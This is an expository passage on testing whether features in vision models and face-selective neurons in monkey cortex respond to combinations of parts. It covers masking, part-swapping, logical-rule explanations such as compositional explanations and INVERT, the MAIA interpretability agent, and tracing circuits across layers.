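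The answer also depended on when they measured the response. The main analyses used the first 40 milliseconds of firing, when the nose, mouth and other eye contributed less than they did later, and only a little. *Dynamic shape synthesis in posterior inferotemporal cortex* (Brincat and Connor, 2006) found a similar sequence for simple shapes. The first responses carried information only about individual pieces of contour, and information about particular arrangements of several pieces built up over the next 60 milliseconds or so. Averaging over the whole response would mix the two stages, so anyone who compares a network's features with neurons needs to say which part of the response they mean.

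Parts can also be the wrong units to test. Ohayon, Freiwald and Tsao (2012), in *What makes a cell face selective?*, showed monkeys a face-like collage whose regions were always present but changed randomly in brightness. In half the cells, changing the combination of contrasts was enough to take the response from nothing to above the response to a real face. The response depended most on which of two regions was brighter, such as whether the nose was brighter than the left eye. The preferences were similar across cells and matched the contrasts that face-detection software uses.

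A contrast relation compares two regions, so neither region can supply it alone. The cells may require several such relations together, or they may add them up and apply a threshold. The wide range of responses is consistent with both.

Sensitivity to relative brightness seriously complicates masking. Suppose a latent responds when the nose is brighter than the eyes, and a researcher covers the nose. If the box is pale grey, it is still brighter than the eyes and the latent stays active, which suggests that the latent doesn't need a nose. But a box darker than the eyes turns the latent off, which suggests that it does. Repeating the test with lighter and darker boxes would reveal the problem.

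### When the parts touch

*Responses to Compound Objects in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* (Sripati and Olson, 2010) raises a more general objection to claims of conjunction. When two parts meet, they create a new shape at the join, and a cell may respond to that shape alone. Sripati and Olson pointed out that the parts touched or nearly touched in the experiments supporting the common view that cells in this area respond to an image if and only if it contains a required combination of parts.

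Two bars that meet in an L form a corner. A cell that detects corners does not fire for either bar alone but fires for the L, so it passes the standard test for conjunction even though it responds to a single cue, the corner.

To separate the two explanations, Sripati and Olson compared images whose parts touched with images whose parts did not. When the parts were separate, their effects combined almost exactly linearly. Departures from linearity were larger when the parts touched, but still weak. This weakens any claim that rests on touching parts alone, though it doesn't prove that the area has no conjunctive cells.

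The same objection applies to the whole-body cells of Wachsmuth and colleagues. The head and body meet at the neck, so neither partial image shows the complete outline from the head to the shoulders. A cell that responds to this outline would not respond to either one. We can't tell from their experiment how many of the nine cells were responding to the outline.

Moving the parts away from each other removes the join, but it also changes their configuration. A feature that needs two bars in an L-shaped arrangement could turn off for either reason. A small gap that leaves the arrangement almost intact helps to separate them, as does an image of the join by itself:

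| What the feature needs | One bar | Touching L | L with a small gap | Bars far apart | Corner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both bars, anywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both bars, arranged as an L | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are idealized predictions, and a gap could disturb a real feature in other ways. For "roaring face", the researcher could cover a narrow strip between the eyes and the nose while leaving both visible, then show the strip alone. If covering the strip turns the latent off and the strip alone activates it, the bridge of the nose is a better candidate for what the latent detects than the pair of eyes and nose. Issa and DiCarlo mention the junction between the eye and the bridge of the nose as one thing that might matter in their "eye" fragments, so a part needs clear boundaries even when it has an everyday name.

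### Swapping parts instead of removing them

Isolated parts have the reverse problem, because cutting a part from an object creates edges that the complete object lacks. Pramod and Arun (2017), in *Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons*, avoided isolated parts for this reason. They placed any of seven shapes at each end of a short stem, which gave 49 objects, seven of them symmetric. They then recorded the responses of 180 cells to these objects.

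With A and B as two possible left ends and C and D as two possible right ends, the interaction can be measured without removing anything:

v(A, C) − v(A, D) − v(B, C) + v(B, D)

If each end contributes a fixed amount, this is zero. Pramod and Arun fitted such a model to all 49 responses at once, with seven contributions for each end and a constant. They expected symmetric objects to deviate from the model, since symmetry is a property of the whole object, but they found no such difference. Across all objects and cells, its predictions correlated with the responses at 0.86 for symmetric objects and 0.87 for asymmetric ones.

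The average correlation for individual cells was 0.68, but even a perfect model would fall short of 1 because firing is noisy. For the roughly half of cells that fired reliably, the model predicted new trials about as well as the cell's own earlier responses did. A cell that fired for just one of the 49 objects would be a perfect conjunction of that object's two ends. The best possible sum of separate responses to the two ends would correlate with that cell's noise-free responses at only 0.5, so most of the reliable cells can't have worked this way. Smaller interactions are harder to exclude because fitting the model also smooths out noise.

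Swapping parts is useful for networks because every image remains a complete object. To test a face latent, a researcher could swap the eyes for buttons and the nose for a cork, separately and together. But swapping can't detect whether the latent needs something in each position, because every image has something there. The measured interaction also depends on the replacements, so buttons that look too much like eyes would make the eyes seem unnecessary.

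Responses in inferotemporal cortex aren't always sums. Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo note in *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* (2005) that a cell's response to its preferred object usually falls when other objects are present. This suppression could hide a weak conjunction. In *Coding of relative size in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (2015), Vighneshvel and Arun changed the sizes of two parts that were joined or separate. In a subpopulation of cells, they found interactions that kept the response similar when both parts grew or shrank together. Those cells' responses depended on the parts' relative size, which a sum of separate contributions can't represent.

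Familiar objects may also differ from arbitrary shapes on a stem. *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* (2022), a review of this work, reports considerable evidence that cells add their responses to several objects, but one study found larger departures from the sum when the objects were in familiar configurations. A face is a very familiar configuration, so the additive model's success on arbitrary shapes is weaker evidence about faces.

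### Cells that are silent for rearranged faces

Other researchers have interpreted the evidence as favouring whole-object cells. *Invariant visual object recognition* (2015) lists as a key property of inferotemporal cells that many respond to whole objects but not to their parts, whether shown individually or scrambled. It cites recordings by Perrett's group, among others. Wachsmuth and colleagues, including Perrett, describe the group's early work differently, recalling that most cells responded to several regions of the face tested in isolation. Both descriptions could be true of different cells, and "many" does not specify a proportion.

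Scrambling a face changes its configuration, but it also moves each part to another place in the visual field, so a cell that stops responding may not depend on the configuration. *Spatiofeatural receptive field modeling of primate IT cortex neurons*, a conference abstract, describes cells that prefer eyes in the upper visual field and mouths in the lower. A cell that responded to eyes alone, but only in the upper visual field, would stop responding if scrambling moved the eyes to the bottom of the picture, even though it needs neither a nose nor a particular arrangement of parts. *Spatially-specific feature tuning drives response properties of macaque IT cortex* also reports that the area a cell responds to seemed to shift when faces were upside down, but that the positions of the individual face parts could explain the shift.

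The remedy is to show each part alone in both its original and its scrambled position. If the eyes activate the feature at the top of the image but not at the bottom, the feature's failure to respond to the scrambled face is not evidence of a conjunction. This applies to vision transformers, which receive information about position, and to any unit read at a fixed place in a convolutional network.

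Turning a face upside down raises a similar problem. When Freiwald and colleagues inverted their cartoon faces, the cells lost their sensitivity to the shape of the eyebrows and gained sensitivity to the shape of the mouth. The researchers suggest that the cells processed the features as if the face were upright, so they treated the mouth, now near the top, as part of the eye region. Rearranging an image can therefore introduce a new cue as well as remove an old one.

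### Responding to faces without a face-like arrangement

In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), Sharma, Vinken and colleagues compared what cells and people need in order to respond to the same images. They paired photographs of objects in which people see a face, such as a belt whose holes look like eyes, with control photographs of the same kinds of object without the illusion. They recorded from 371 sites in eight monkeys, each picking up several cells, and called a site face-selective if its responses clearly separated real faces from other objects.

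Their measure, d′, is the difference between the average responses to two groups of images, divided by the typical spread of the responses. The face-selective sites responded more to the illusory faces than to the controls, with an average d′ of 0.3 in central inferotemporal cortex and 0.53 in anterior inferotemporal cortex. Sharma and colleagues then cut the photographs into quarters and either shuffled them or showed each quarter alone. The table gives the resulting d′ as a percentage of its value for the complete photographs. For people, the percentages are based on ratings of how easily they could see a face.

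| Images | Central sites | Anterior sites | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled quarters | 37% | 57% | 15.4% |
| Quarters with the "eyes", shown alone | 75% | 78% | 15.5% |
| Other quarters, shown alone | 43% | 12–15% | – |

The "eye" quarters alone preserved most of the cells' selectivity but had almost no effect on people, who relied on the arrangement of the pieces. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the complete illusory faces 7.2 and the shuffled ones 1.8. The 1.8 may overstate the effect of the shuffled images, because people who said they never mentally reassembled the pieces rated them 0.9, about the same as ordinary objects.

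The percentages are based on d′, so they aren't shares of the response. For the central sites, the two rows for isolated quarters add up to 118%, while the sum of the responses to all four quarters gave 78%. In the anterior sites, all four quarters together gave 63%, less than the "eye" quarters by themselves. This can happen because d′ falls if an extra quarter adds more variation than useful signal. Measuring an interaction would require the average responses themselves.

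Shuffling reduced the face-selective cells' selectivity considerably, but it also reduced selectivity at sites that weren't face-selective. In the anterior region, both fell by about 0.31. Much of the loss therefore appears to be a general effect of cutting up and rearranging a photograph. The equivalent control for a network is to measure how the shuffled images affect features unrelated to faces. If those features lose as much activation as the face feature, the loss is poor evidence that the face feature needs a particular arrangement.

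Sharma and colleagues also predicted each site's preference for illusory faces from its responses to ordinary objects, using features from a convolutional network. The predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.71 in the central region and 0.76 in the anterior one, although they fitted the model without any real or illusory faces. Generic features, such as dark holes or round shapes, seem to explain much of the preference. The study shows that a cell can favour images in which people see faces even if it doesn't use the arrangement that makes people see them. It can't establish that the same cells ignore the arrangement of a real face, because illusory faces contain no real eyes.

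Evidence from real faces suggests something similar, even in the most anterior face patches. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) swapped features between images of monkeys and tested 208 face-selective cells. The cells responded mainly to local features and were only minimally selective for combinations of them.

A preference for faces can also come from competition between units. *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons* (2017) describes an artificial model in which one set of units for faces and another for objects compete to explain each image. This competition makes the face units respond strongly to faces and hardly at all to objects. If a lone nose failed to activate a face unit, the reason could be that the object units explained the nose better, rather than that the face unit multiplied its eye and nose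 inputs.

So we can't safely infer the rule a latent follows from the category of its top images. A latent whose top images are all roaring lions could respond to one eye in an outline, to a contrast between two regions or to the mane. For the same reason, we can't predict whether a latent will respond to a test image by judging whether the image still looks like a face.

The evidence for a face can also lie outside the face. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) recorded from two face-selective areas while monkeys viewed complex natural scenes. Cells responded where a body indicated a face ought to be, even when something else was there. Experiments with isolated images had generally found that face cells don't respond to bodies. If a latent behaves this way, hiding the lion's face may barely reduce the activation, so the test should include the body as a part.

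## Describing features automatically with logical rules

Testing every combination of parts is impractical for thousands of features, so several methods automatically generate a candidate rule for each feature, most without altering any images. Some of these rules contain the word AND, but they do not necessarily describe conjunctive features. In the original method, AND has a narrower meaning that excludes combinations such as eyes and a nose.

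### Matching activations to labelled regions

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection, which labels each unit with the one concept whose location in the images best matches the unit's activation. Mu and Andreas instead searched for logical formulas that combine concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The test photographs came with labels for 1,105 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts and colours.

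For each unit, the search has four steps:

1. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image, and mark the pixels where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5% across all the images.
2. Compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry a concept's label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|. The counts run over the whole dataset.
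3. Keep the ten best concepts, join each of them to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, and keep the ten best formulas.
4. Repeat step 3 until the formulas reach a maximum length.

Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula for the same unit included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and raised the IoU to 0.17. Across all units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

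Even the longer formulas fit poorly. If a formula selects as many pixels as the unit activates, an IoU of 0.099 means that the unit is inactive on 82% of the pixels the formula selects. Some of the improvement is automatic, because the search has more formulas to choose from. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially.

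Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31% of them responded to at least some unrelated things. They sorted the other 88 into three groups:

| Group | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts | 50 (57%) | Kinds of tower, or things found in bathrooms |
| Unrelated concepts that look alike | 28 (32%) | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which all have vertical rails |
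| One concept with exceptions | 10 (12%) | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |

None of these groups is for units that need two things together.

### AND applies to single pixels

A pixel satisfies "eye AND nose" only if it carries both labels. No pixel does, so the formula selects nothing, its IoU is zero, and the search can never return it. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that AND removes every location that has only one label. In two of the three datasets they tested, with 25 and 847 concepts, no labels overlap, so an AND formula is always empty, whatever the units respond to.

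When AND appears, it usually joins labels of different kinds, such as a colour and an object in "white AND table". Among formulas with three concepts, Mu and Andreas found "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)" most often, with the search assigning it to four units. "Bedroom" is a scene label that covers the whole image, so "bed AND bedroom" selects the pixels of beds in bedrooms but not of beds in shops. This is closer to a conjunction, although a bedroom is a type of scene and can't be shown or hidden the way a nose can.

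A conjunctive feature is more likely to get an OR formula. Suppose a latent activates only when eyes and a nose are both present, and its activation covers both parts. Its active pixels are the eye pixels plus the nose pixels, so the best formula is "eye OR nose". In photographs where eyes and noses always appear together, this formula has an IoU of 1, even though neither part alone would activate the latent. OR in these formulas describes where the latent is active, so it doesn't show that either part is enough to activate it.

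The usual repair is an operator that looks beyond a single pixel. La Rosa and Gilpin list relative position among the relations that researchers have added to the search. For eyes and a nose, the choice of operator makes a large difference:

| Formula | What it selects |
|---|---|
| eye AND nose, by pixel | Nothing |
| eye OR nose, by pixel | All eye pixels and all nose pixels |
| eye WITH nose | Eye pixels in images that also contain a nose |
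| eye CLOSE TO nose | Eye pixels with a nose within a set distance |
| eye AND nose, by image | Whole images that contain both |

WITH and CLOSE TO can express the combination, but they still require the latent to activate on one of the combined parts. They would not help with a latent like "Despair", whose activation peaked on a bare floor.

### Rules for whole images

INVERT, a method from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), doesn't use locations. It reduces each unit's activation to one number per image, usually the average over positions, and labels each image with the concepts it contains. "Eyes AND nose" is then true of every image that has both, wherever they are. The method also works on values read from a vision transformer's class token, which have no location to compare with a mask.

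INVERT scores a formula by its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image satisfying the formula activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A standard statistical test then gives the probability of getting a score this high by chance, which IoU does not provide.

INVERT can find conjunctions only if the images are labelled with all the parts they show. Bykov and colleagues mostly used the ImageNet validation images, each of which belongs to exactly one of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories such as "truck". Two separate classes never share an image, so joining them with AND selects no images.

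Bykov and colleagues also found that the highest scores usually went to single, narrow classes. To get broader descriptions, they set a minimum, up to 1%, for the share of images each formula had to cover. This makes conjunctions less likely to qualify, because two parts can't appear together in more images than either one appears in.

INVERT identified the correct class for 73% to 87% of the output units in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. The correct answer for each output unit is known and is a single class, so this is good evidence that the score picks out the right concept, but not that the method can identify a combination of concepts.

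### Better searches and more labels

A search that keeps only the best few formulas at each step can miss a good AND formula. Suppose a unit activates on exactly the 100 pixels that show white tables, in a dataset with 1,000 table pixels and 10,000 white ones. "White AND table" has an IoU of 1, but "table" alone scores 0.1 and "white" alone 0.01. If ten other concepts score above 0.1, the search drops both concepts after the first step and may never try them together.

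To find out how often this happens, La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that always returns the best formula up to a given length. For each unfinished formula, it calculates the highest IoU that adding more concepts could produce, and discards the formula if another is certain to do better. On the dataset with overlapping labels, the older search had missed the best formula for 9% of the units they examined in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Conference slides for *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* also report 26% for EfficientViT.

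The formulas the older method missed often contained AND or AND NOT, so it probably undercounts such formulas. But the fit improved only slightly, with the average IoU for the affected units in ResNet-18 rising from 0.073 to 0.077. Both searches build formulas by adding one concept at a time, so neither can return "(eyes AND nose) OR (wheel AND window)", which would describe a polysemantic unit with two separate conjunctions.

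The 0.5% threshold can also make an additive feature look perfectly conjunctive. Suppose a feature gives 0.5 for the eyes, 0.5 for the nose and 1 for both. If the threshold falls at 0.8, only images with both parts count as active. La Rosa and colleagues divide each unit's non-zero activations into several ranges and find a formula for each range. If the formulas can express the combination, then for the additive feature they should give the single parts in the middle range and both parts in the top range. A conjunctive feature should have few activations in the middle range.

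La Rosa and colleagues also propose a check that does alter the images. It hides everything except the regions the formula names, then measures how closely the unit's activations match those on the full image. This can show whether the named regions together are enough to produce the unit's response, but not how they combine to produce it.

This approach also requires people to label the images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human labels with a segmentation model that can outline any concept a user names. On a scene-recognition network, the resulting formulas fit the activations about as well as formulas based on human labels. For the highest range of activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human labels.

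A user could now ask for eyes, noses and mouths in any collection of photographs, but AND still works pixel by pixel. The user can sort the concepts into separate lists, and the segmentation model gives each pixel one concept from each list, so eyes and noses on the same list never overlap. Putting them on different lists might be worse, because the model must assign every pixel a concept from each list. If "nose" is the closest match to an eye on a list without "eye", the model could label the eye as a nose, and "eye AND nose" would then select eyes.

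### When ten images decide the rule

Even a method that handles AND correctly has to rely on the photographs available. Suppose a dataset has 300 images with a nose, 290 of which also show eyes. A feature is active in 280 of those 290 and nowhere else. Counting whole images instead of pixels gives these overlaps:

| Rule | Images that satisfy it | Active images among them | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
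| Nose | 300 | 280 | 280/300 = 0.933 |
| Eyes and nose | 290 | 280 | 280/290 = 0.966 |

If the feature is conjunctive, the search correctly selects "eyes and nose", but this result depends only on the ten images that show a nose without eyes. If the feature were active in five of them, the overlaps would be 0.950 for "nose" and 0.949 for "eyes and nose", and the search would select "nose" even though hiding the eyes halved the chance of activation.

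If eyes made no difference, the probability that all ten images would fall among the 20 inactive ones would be less than one in a trillion, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The main concern is that the ten images may differ from the others in some other way. If they are all extreme close-ups, the feature may be inactive because the nose is too large. La Rosa and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a unit that responds to photographs of planes. It is hard to tell whether the unit detects planes or planes in the sky.

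The numbers also don't show how the feature responds to eyes without a nose. If this dataset has no such images, the rule "eyes" selects the same 290 images as "eyes and nose", and both rules score 0.966.

In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin found the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". It seems to describe a unit that ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such pictures. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but excludes dining rooms only for flowers, which do appear there.

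### Agents that make their own images

An agent that generates or edits images can create the missing cases. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, which combines a set of tools with GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. MAIA writes short programs that find the 15 images that most activate a unit, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and record the unit's activation on each. It can then form a hypothesis and test it. In one example, it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and in another it added antelope horns to a horse.

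To see whether MAIA reaches the right answer, Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons with known rules. Each uses an object detector and a segmentation model to find a named concept, and outputs the detector's confidence that the concept is present. There are three kinds:

- Monosemantic neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes.
- Polysemantic neurons respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments.
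- Conditional neurons respond to one concept only if another is present. One of them responds to dogs only when there is a leash.

The dog-and-leash neuron is conjunctive, but it highlights only the dog. Matching a formula to it pixel by pixel would therefore give "dog", although "dog WITH leash" would be the exact description.

Human judges saw the true rule for a neuron and two descriptions of the neuron, and chose the description that better matched the rule. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an earlier model that describes a neuron from the images that activate it most, in 73% of trials. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to human experts' in 53% of trials, and the experts' to MILAN's in 83%, although the experts described only a quarter of the neurons.

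These results combine all three kinds of neuron, so we can't tell from them how well MAIA does on the conditional ones. They also measure only which description was preferred, and one can be strongly preferred when both are wrong. For the dog-and-leash neuron, "dogs" would easily beat "grassy lawns" even though it doesn't mention the leash.

The true rule is unknown for units in trained networks, so Shaham and colleagues tested how well each description predicted activation. A language model chose seven image prompts that fitted the description and seven that didn't, and an image generator turned them into pictures. Images matching MAIA's descriptions activated the units more strongly than those matching MILAN's, and often as strongly as those matching human experts' descriptions. But an image generator asked for "a nose" will often draw a whole face. If it added eyes to six of the seven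 pictures, "nose" would score 86% as high as "eyes and nose" for a perfectly conjunctive unit.

A different experiment gives better evidence that MAIA can separate things that usually occur together. Shaham and colleagues used a network trained on four dog breeds, each mostly shown against one kind of background. MAIA examined 50 informative units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier using only those units reached 83.7% accuracy on images with different pairings of breed and background, compared with 73.1% for the original network. When GPT-4V selected units from their top images without running experiments, accuracy was 69.0%. The large gap between MAIA's and GPT-4V's results suggests that making new images helped, though this is only one artificial dataset.

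### Where the agents fail

Testing a conjunction requires an image with one part missing, which MAIA's tools could not reliably produce. The editing tool sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. The image generator was unreliable with prompts such as a flagpole without a flag. If a leash remains in an image meant to show a dog without one, the neuron stays active, which could lead to the wrong conclusion that the leash doesn't matter.

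Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to request replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, rather than removals. This reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. They report that MAIA needs human supervision because it tends to seek confirmation of its first idea and draw conclusions from a few images. A better image generator improved its descriptions, so an agent built with current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A fixed list of partial images, like the one in a controlled combination test, would also leave less room for confirmation bias.

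Cost limits how widely researchers can use such agents. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that running MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper model, cost about $65 for 100 units of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. These figures include repeat runs for the roughly 10 and 20 units, respectively, that got no description the first time. At the same prices, describing an SAE with 32,768 latents would cost about $21,000 to $38,000. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for thousands of SAE features but affordable for a handful, so it makes sense to choose the candidates with a cheaper method.

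### Short labels and easy negatives

Methods that use less compute usually show a model the top images once and ask for a label. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a typical example for models that process images and text. The method selects up to five samples that strongly activate a feature and asks for one short sentence with no hedging. A model then checks the sentence against other activating samples and random negatives. Adding heatmaps that show where the model was attending typically raised the score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

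We can't identify the rule from the top images alone, and adding random negatives (images where the feature is inactive) helps little. Suppose the earlier dataset has 1,000 images, so the feature is inactive in 720, and only ten of those show a nose without eyes. A random sample of 20 negatives will include none of the ten about three times out of four, and "nose" will then fit the images as well as "eyes and nose".

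A single-sentence description may also hide the structure of the rule. *NeuronScope* (2026), which studies language models, notes that a single description of a polysemantic neuron tends to be a vague generalisation that predicts the neuron's activation poorly. In a vision model, the label "animal faces" could likewise describe a feature that needs both eyes and a nose, one that needs either, or one that responds to fur.

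These checks would be much more useful for finding conjunctions if the negatives were chosen deliberately. If the negatives included noses without eyes and eyes without noses, the rules "nose" and "eyes" would both produce false positives for a conjunctive feature, while "eyes and nose" would not. Such natural photographs are rare but easy to find once the parts have labels, and generated images could supply the rest.

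## Tracing where the combination is computed

Test images and logical rules describe when a feature responds, but not how the response arises. The network could combine the eye and nose signals in an early layer or a late one. It might also never combine them, since an SAE's own threshold can turn two separate signals into a latent that seems to require both. To tell these cases apart, researchers look at the earlier features that feed into the one they are studying.

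### Reading the weights

In a convolutional network, the search can start with the weights. A unit has a separate weight for each earlier feature at each position in its neighbourhood, so a map of the weights shows where each feature affects the unit. Olah and colleagues used such maps to explain the car unit in InceptionV1, which combines features for windows above, a car body, and wheels below. The maps are direct evidence of how the features are arranged, which masked photographs don't settle.

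It is much weaker evidence of conjunction. Suppose the three units below each have a weight of 1 for each of the three parts and differ only in their bias. Each input is 0 or 1.

| Bias | One part | Two parts | All three | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Adds the parts |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Needs any two |
| −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Needs all three |

All three would produce the same diagram of a car assembled from its parts.

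The bias also can't establish that a unit computes a conjunction, because one unusually strong input can cross the threshold alone. The unit also has many other inputs, whose small contributions raise or lower the total from one photograph to the next. It is safer to record the inputs on real photographs of cars, set the wheel inputs to zero and recalculate the output. The photograph itself stays the same, so no part of it has to be filled in.

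### Inhibition

Many of those other inputs have negative weights. In *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) argue that describing a unit as an assembly of parts is incomplete, because half of the weights in a typical network are negative. They report that experiments with "virtual lesioning" of inhibitory connections support this, but their conference abstract gives no figures.

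Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, point out that collecting the images that push a unit's value furthest below zero makes little sense as a way to study inhibition when a ReLU follows the unit, because the ReLU turns −0.1 and −10 into the same zero. They look for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at once. Their example is a banana feature and a duck's bill. If the bill's colour and shape excite the feature, something else about the duck has to cancel the excitation.

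To find tense images, they multiply each activation hᵢ in an earlier layer by the gradient of the feature f with respect to it, and add up the positive and negative products separately:

Sᵢ = hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ,  E⁺ = Σᵢ max(Sᵢ, 0),  E⁻ = Σᵢ max(−Sᵢ, 0)

An image is tense if the summed excitation E⁺ and the summed inhibition E⁻ are both large. The difference E⁺ − E⁻ should track the feature's value. For 20 randomly chosen class outputs, it did so almost perfectly in most hidden layers but poorly at the pixels. For a curve detector in InceptionV1, some tense images had an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, which is harder to interpret.

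In a combination test, the two sums help distinguish between possible causes of a zero on the "eyes only" image. If E⁺ is small, the eyes hardly excite the feature. If both sums are large, the eyes excite it but something else cancels the effect.

Cancellation can produce a conjunction in which one part supplies no excitation. Suppose a feature gets +1 from the eyes and −1 from a detector for bare skin where the nose would normally be. The eyes alone then give 0, the nose alone gives 0, and the two together give 1. The feature needs something to cover that skin, but a button would work as well as a nose. Covering the nose with a grey box might trigger the same kind of inhibition, which is another reason to try more than one fill-in.

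Superposition makes tense images harder to interpret. When feature directions overlap, an unrelated feature can excite the target by accident, and a negative weight may be there only to cancel that excitation. Hamblin and colleagues warn that both sums could then be large on an image that contains nothing relevant to the target feature.

### Where parts meet in a transformer

Weight maps are less helpful in a vision transformer, because the influence of one patch on another depends on the image. With a single set of attention weights, each layer updates the token at patch i as follows:

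hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

V is a table of learned weights, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from patch i to patch j. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately and adds its output to that token. Every layer adds to this running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

A token that takes in information from an eye patch and a nose patch adds the evidence for both, but a conjunction requires a further step. The MLP can provide it by applying a threshold to the sum, like the unit with a bias of −1.5. Attention can also produce a conjunction without the MLP, because it multiplies aᵢⱼ by hⱼ. If the token at the nose gives large weights only to eye patches, aᵢⱼ depends on the nose and hⱼ on the eyes, so their product is large only when both are present.

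The residual stream makes it possible to work out which step is responsible. The four-term interaction applies to a whole list of activations just as it does to a single number:

Δh = h(eyes, nose) − h(eyes) − h(nose) + h(∅)

At the input, Δh is zero. If the parts don't overlap and the fill-in stays the same, the four images cancel pixel by pixel, and the step that turns patches into tokens is linear. (Some models, including CLIP, rescale the tokens straight afterwards, which can add a little interaction.) From there on, each layer adds its own output. The interaction in a latent's value before its ReLU is therefore the sum of what every attention step and every MLP adds along the latent's encoder direction e:

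e · Δh = Σ (e · Δattention + e · ΔMLP), summed over the layers

If the total is 2.0 and the layer 9 MLP supplies 1.5 of it, most of the combination enters the latent's direction at layer 9.

The conjunction could still have arisen earlier, with layer 9 copying it from another direction. A stricter test runs the model on the complete image but replaces the activations at some earlier layer with the additive prediction, h(eyes) + h(nose) − h(∅). This keeps the two separate signals and removes any combination the network has formed by that point. If the latent still activates, later layers can build the conjunction from the separate signals. If it doesn't, either those layers relied on a combination formed earlier or the artificial activations were too unusual for them to process normally.

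### What the tracing tools test

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 trace features across layers automatically. None of the studies below compares removing one part with removing both, but some of their results are still relevant.

Kim and colleagues build an interlayer concept graph for ResNet-50. They summarize each layer with concept vectors, eight per channel. To estimate how much each concept contributes to those in a later layer, they run only the part of the network between the two layers and apply integrated gradients to the strength of each earlier concept. In one graph, a "red" concept in a lower layer contributes to a "bird chest" concept, which contributes to the class "house finch".

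They checked the links on 100 photographs by adding or deleting the earlier concepts in order of estimated importance, and integrated gradients ranked the concepts best. Sometimes the later concept rose above its normal level when only the positive contributors were present and returned to normal when the negative ones were added back, which is a clear sign of inhibition. But adding concepts in one order leaves the same gap as inserting image patches in one order. The links also split credit equally, as integrated gradients does, so they look the same for a conjunction and a sum.

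*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies a similar idea to transformers. It trains an SAE on the residual stream at each layer and links latents in neighbouring layers. The link from latent u to latent d has the strength

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score of the class and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. If m is the activation of a chosen latent instead, the same formula traces what feeds that latent. The method averages over patches and bypasses the details of attention, which keeps the graphs readable but hides which patches attention brought together.

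For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the graph shows latents for green in layers 0 to 5, for round shapes from layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8. At layer 9, a latent activates only for Granny Smiths and, according to the paper, combines colour and shape. This is a plausible place for a conjunction, but the graph would look the same if green and roundness each contributed half of the activation. Checking the latent's response to a red apple and a green cushion would be a better test.

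The paper evaluated its graphs on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. In a transformer trained on labelled images, keeping only the selected latents preserved 94.1% of the class score, averaged over graphs of different sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen latents. Removing the selected latents in one layer lowered the activations of those in later layers by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% in random graphs, so the links are at least partly causal. But the test can't distinguish conjunctive features from additive ones, because either kind would lose its activation when all of a layer's selected latents are removed together.

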